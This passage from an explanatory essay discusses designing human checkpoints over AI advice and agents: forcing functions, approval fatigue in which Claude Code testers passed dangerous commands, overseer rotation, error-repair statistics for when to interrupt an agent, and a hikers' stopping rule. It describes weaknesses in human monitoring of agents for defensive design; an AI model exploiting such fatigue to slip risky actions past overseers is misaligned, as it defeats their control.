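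Across all questions, counting both right and wrong advice, people identified the ingredient about equally often with forcing functions (57%) and without them (56%). Since forcing functions helped when the AI was wrong, they must have hurt when it was right, and the averages suggest a drop of about five percentage points. That loss may be acceptable if following bad advice is much worse than ignoring good advice. People also tended to do better on the AI's errors with designs they liked less, which is a problem for a company that wants satisfied users.

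Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much disruption can also add to people's mental load and make them perform worse. A pause provides time but no evidence, which may explain the difference. A driver who pulls over for ten minutes without a map or a road sign will probably learn nothing. In the meal task, people could use the time to look at the photograph, an independent source.

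Approval prompts are another kind of built-in checkpoint, but they become less effective as people answer more of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls it *approval fatigue* when people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. The testers of Claude Code likewise blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

Prompting users only before steps that can't be undone would keep the number of prompts down. But those testers let most of the dangerous commands through even at the start, so a prompt also needs to make the user compare something. Before an agent deletes files, for example, the software could ask how many the user expects to lose and only then show the agent's list. This borrows the idea of having users choose first from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, and it may not work as well with people who see it every day.

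The checkpoint can also be given to someone else, since fresh observers have caught misdiagnoses that the original operators missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating the people who oversee agents to protect their attention. The newcomer should look at the evidence before hearing the explanation. Because this takes a second person's time, it suits a few important checkpoints better than routine approvals.

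### When it is wasteful to interrupt an agent

A rule that stops an agent at its first mistake would often interrupt a repair. In the recordings that Duan and colleagues studied, agents fixed 55% of their errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks without help. The median repair came two steps after the error on the desktop and three on the web, though a few took up to 78 steps.

These figures give a rough idea of how long to wait. If half of the desktop repairs are complete after two steps, about 27% of all desktop errors are fixed by then. About another 27% are fixed later, and 45% are still not fixed when the recording ends.

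| | Chance of a repair when the error appears | Chance if the error remains after the median repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks | 55% | About 38% |
| Web tasks | 33% | About 20% |

If the user can undo a mistake, such as a click in the wrong box, stopping the agent immediately is usually wasteful. A reasonable rule would be to let it take two or three more steps and intervene if the error is still there. If the next step would submit the form, the user should stop the agent first.

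The wait should also depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66% of its desktop errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46%. Current models may do better.

An agent that repairs one error may still fail the task. Agents completed 60% of tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired only some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Harder tasks may produce both more unrepaired errors and more failures, so the unrepaired errors may not have caused all of the difference. But a user who has watched an agent fix one mistake should still ask whether others remain.

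Software may eventually help people decide whether to step in. Duan and colleagues built a program that looks at up to five recent steps and predicts whether an agent will repair an error. Its predictions were correct about 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the model, but it missed 25% to 41% of the errors that the agents never repaired. The researchers did not test interventions, so they can't say how much stepping in would have helped.

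### A stopping rule for a day's walk

Suppose four friends plan to climb 1,000 metres to a summit and return the same way. A chatbot has told them the climb takes four hours. They will set off at 08:00 and want to be back by 18:00, which leaves a margin before dark at 19:30. To be cautious, they assume the descent will take as long as the climb. They have ten hours, so they must turn round after five, at 13:00.

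To reach the summit by then, they need to climb at least 200 metres an hour. The night before, they write down this rule:

| Part of the rule | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Cue | Height gained each hour, which they work out from landmarks and contour lines on a paper map |
| Limit | If they gain less than 200 metres in each of two consecutive hours, they turn back |
| Turn-back time | 13:00, wherever they are |
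| Who may call it | Any of the four, without a vote |

Suppose the chatbot is wrong and the group can climb only 150 metres an hour. By 10:00, they have climbed 300 metres, and their pace was below the limit in both hours, so they turn back and reach the car by noon. If they had set only the turn-back time, they would have climbed 750 metres and reached the car at 18:00. With no rule, they would have reached the summit at 14:40 and the car at 21:20, nearly two hours after dark.

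The limit will sometimes make a group turn back after a slow start, even though it might have sped up and reached the summit in time. The friends have to accept this before they leave.

The slowest walker may have the best reason to turn back but be the least willing to say so. One person therefore reads out the altitude every hour, even when all is well, and anyone who sees that the group has reached a limit says, "That's the limit, we're turning back." The group also checks the map before climbing down anything they could not climb back up.

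They may carry on only if someone can name a danger that makes turning back riskier, such as lightning on the ridge behind them, and being twenty minutes from the summit doesn't count as a reason.
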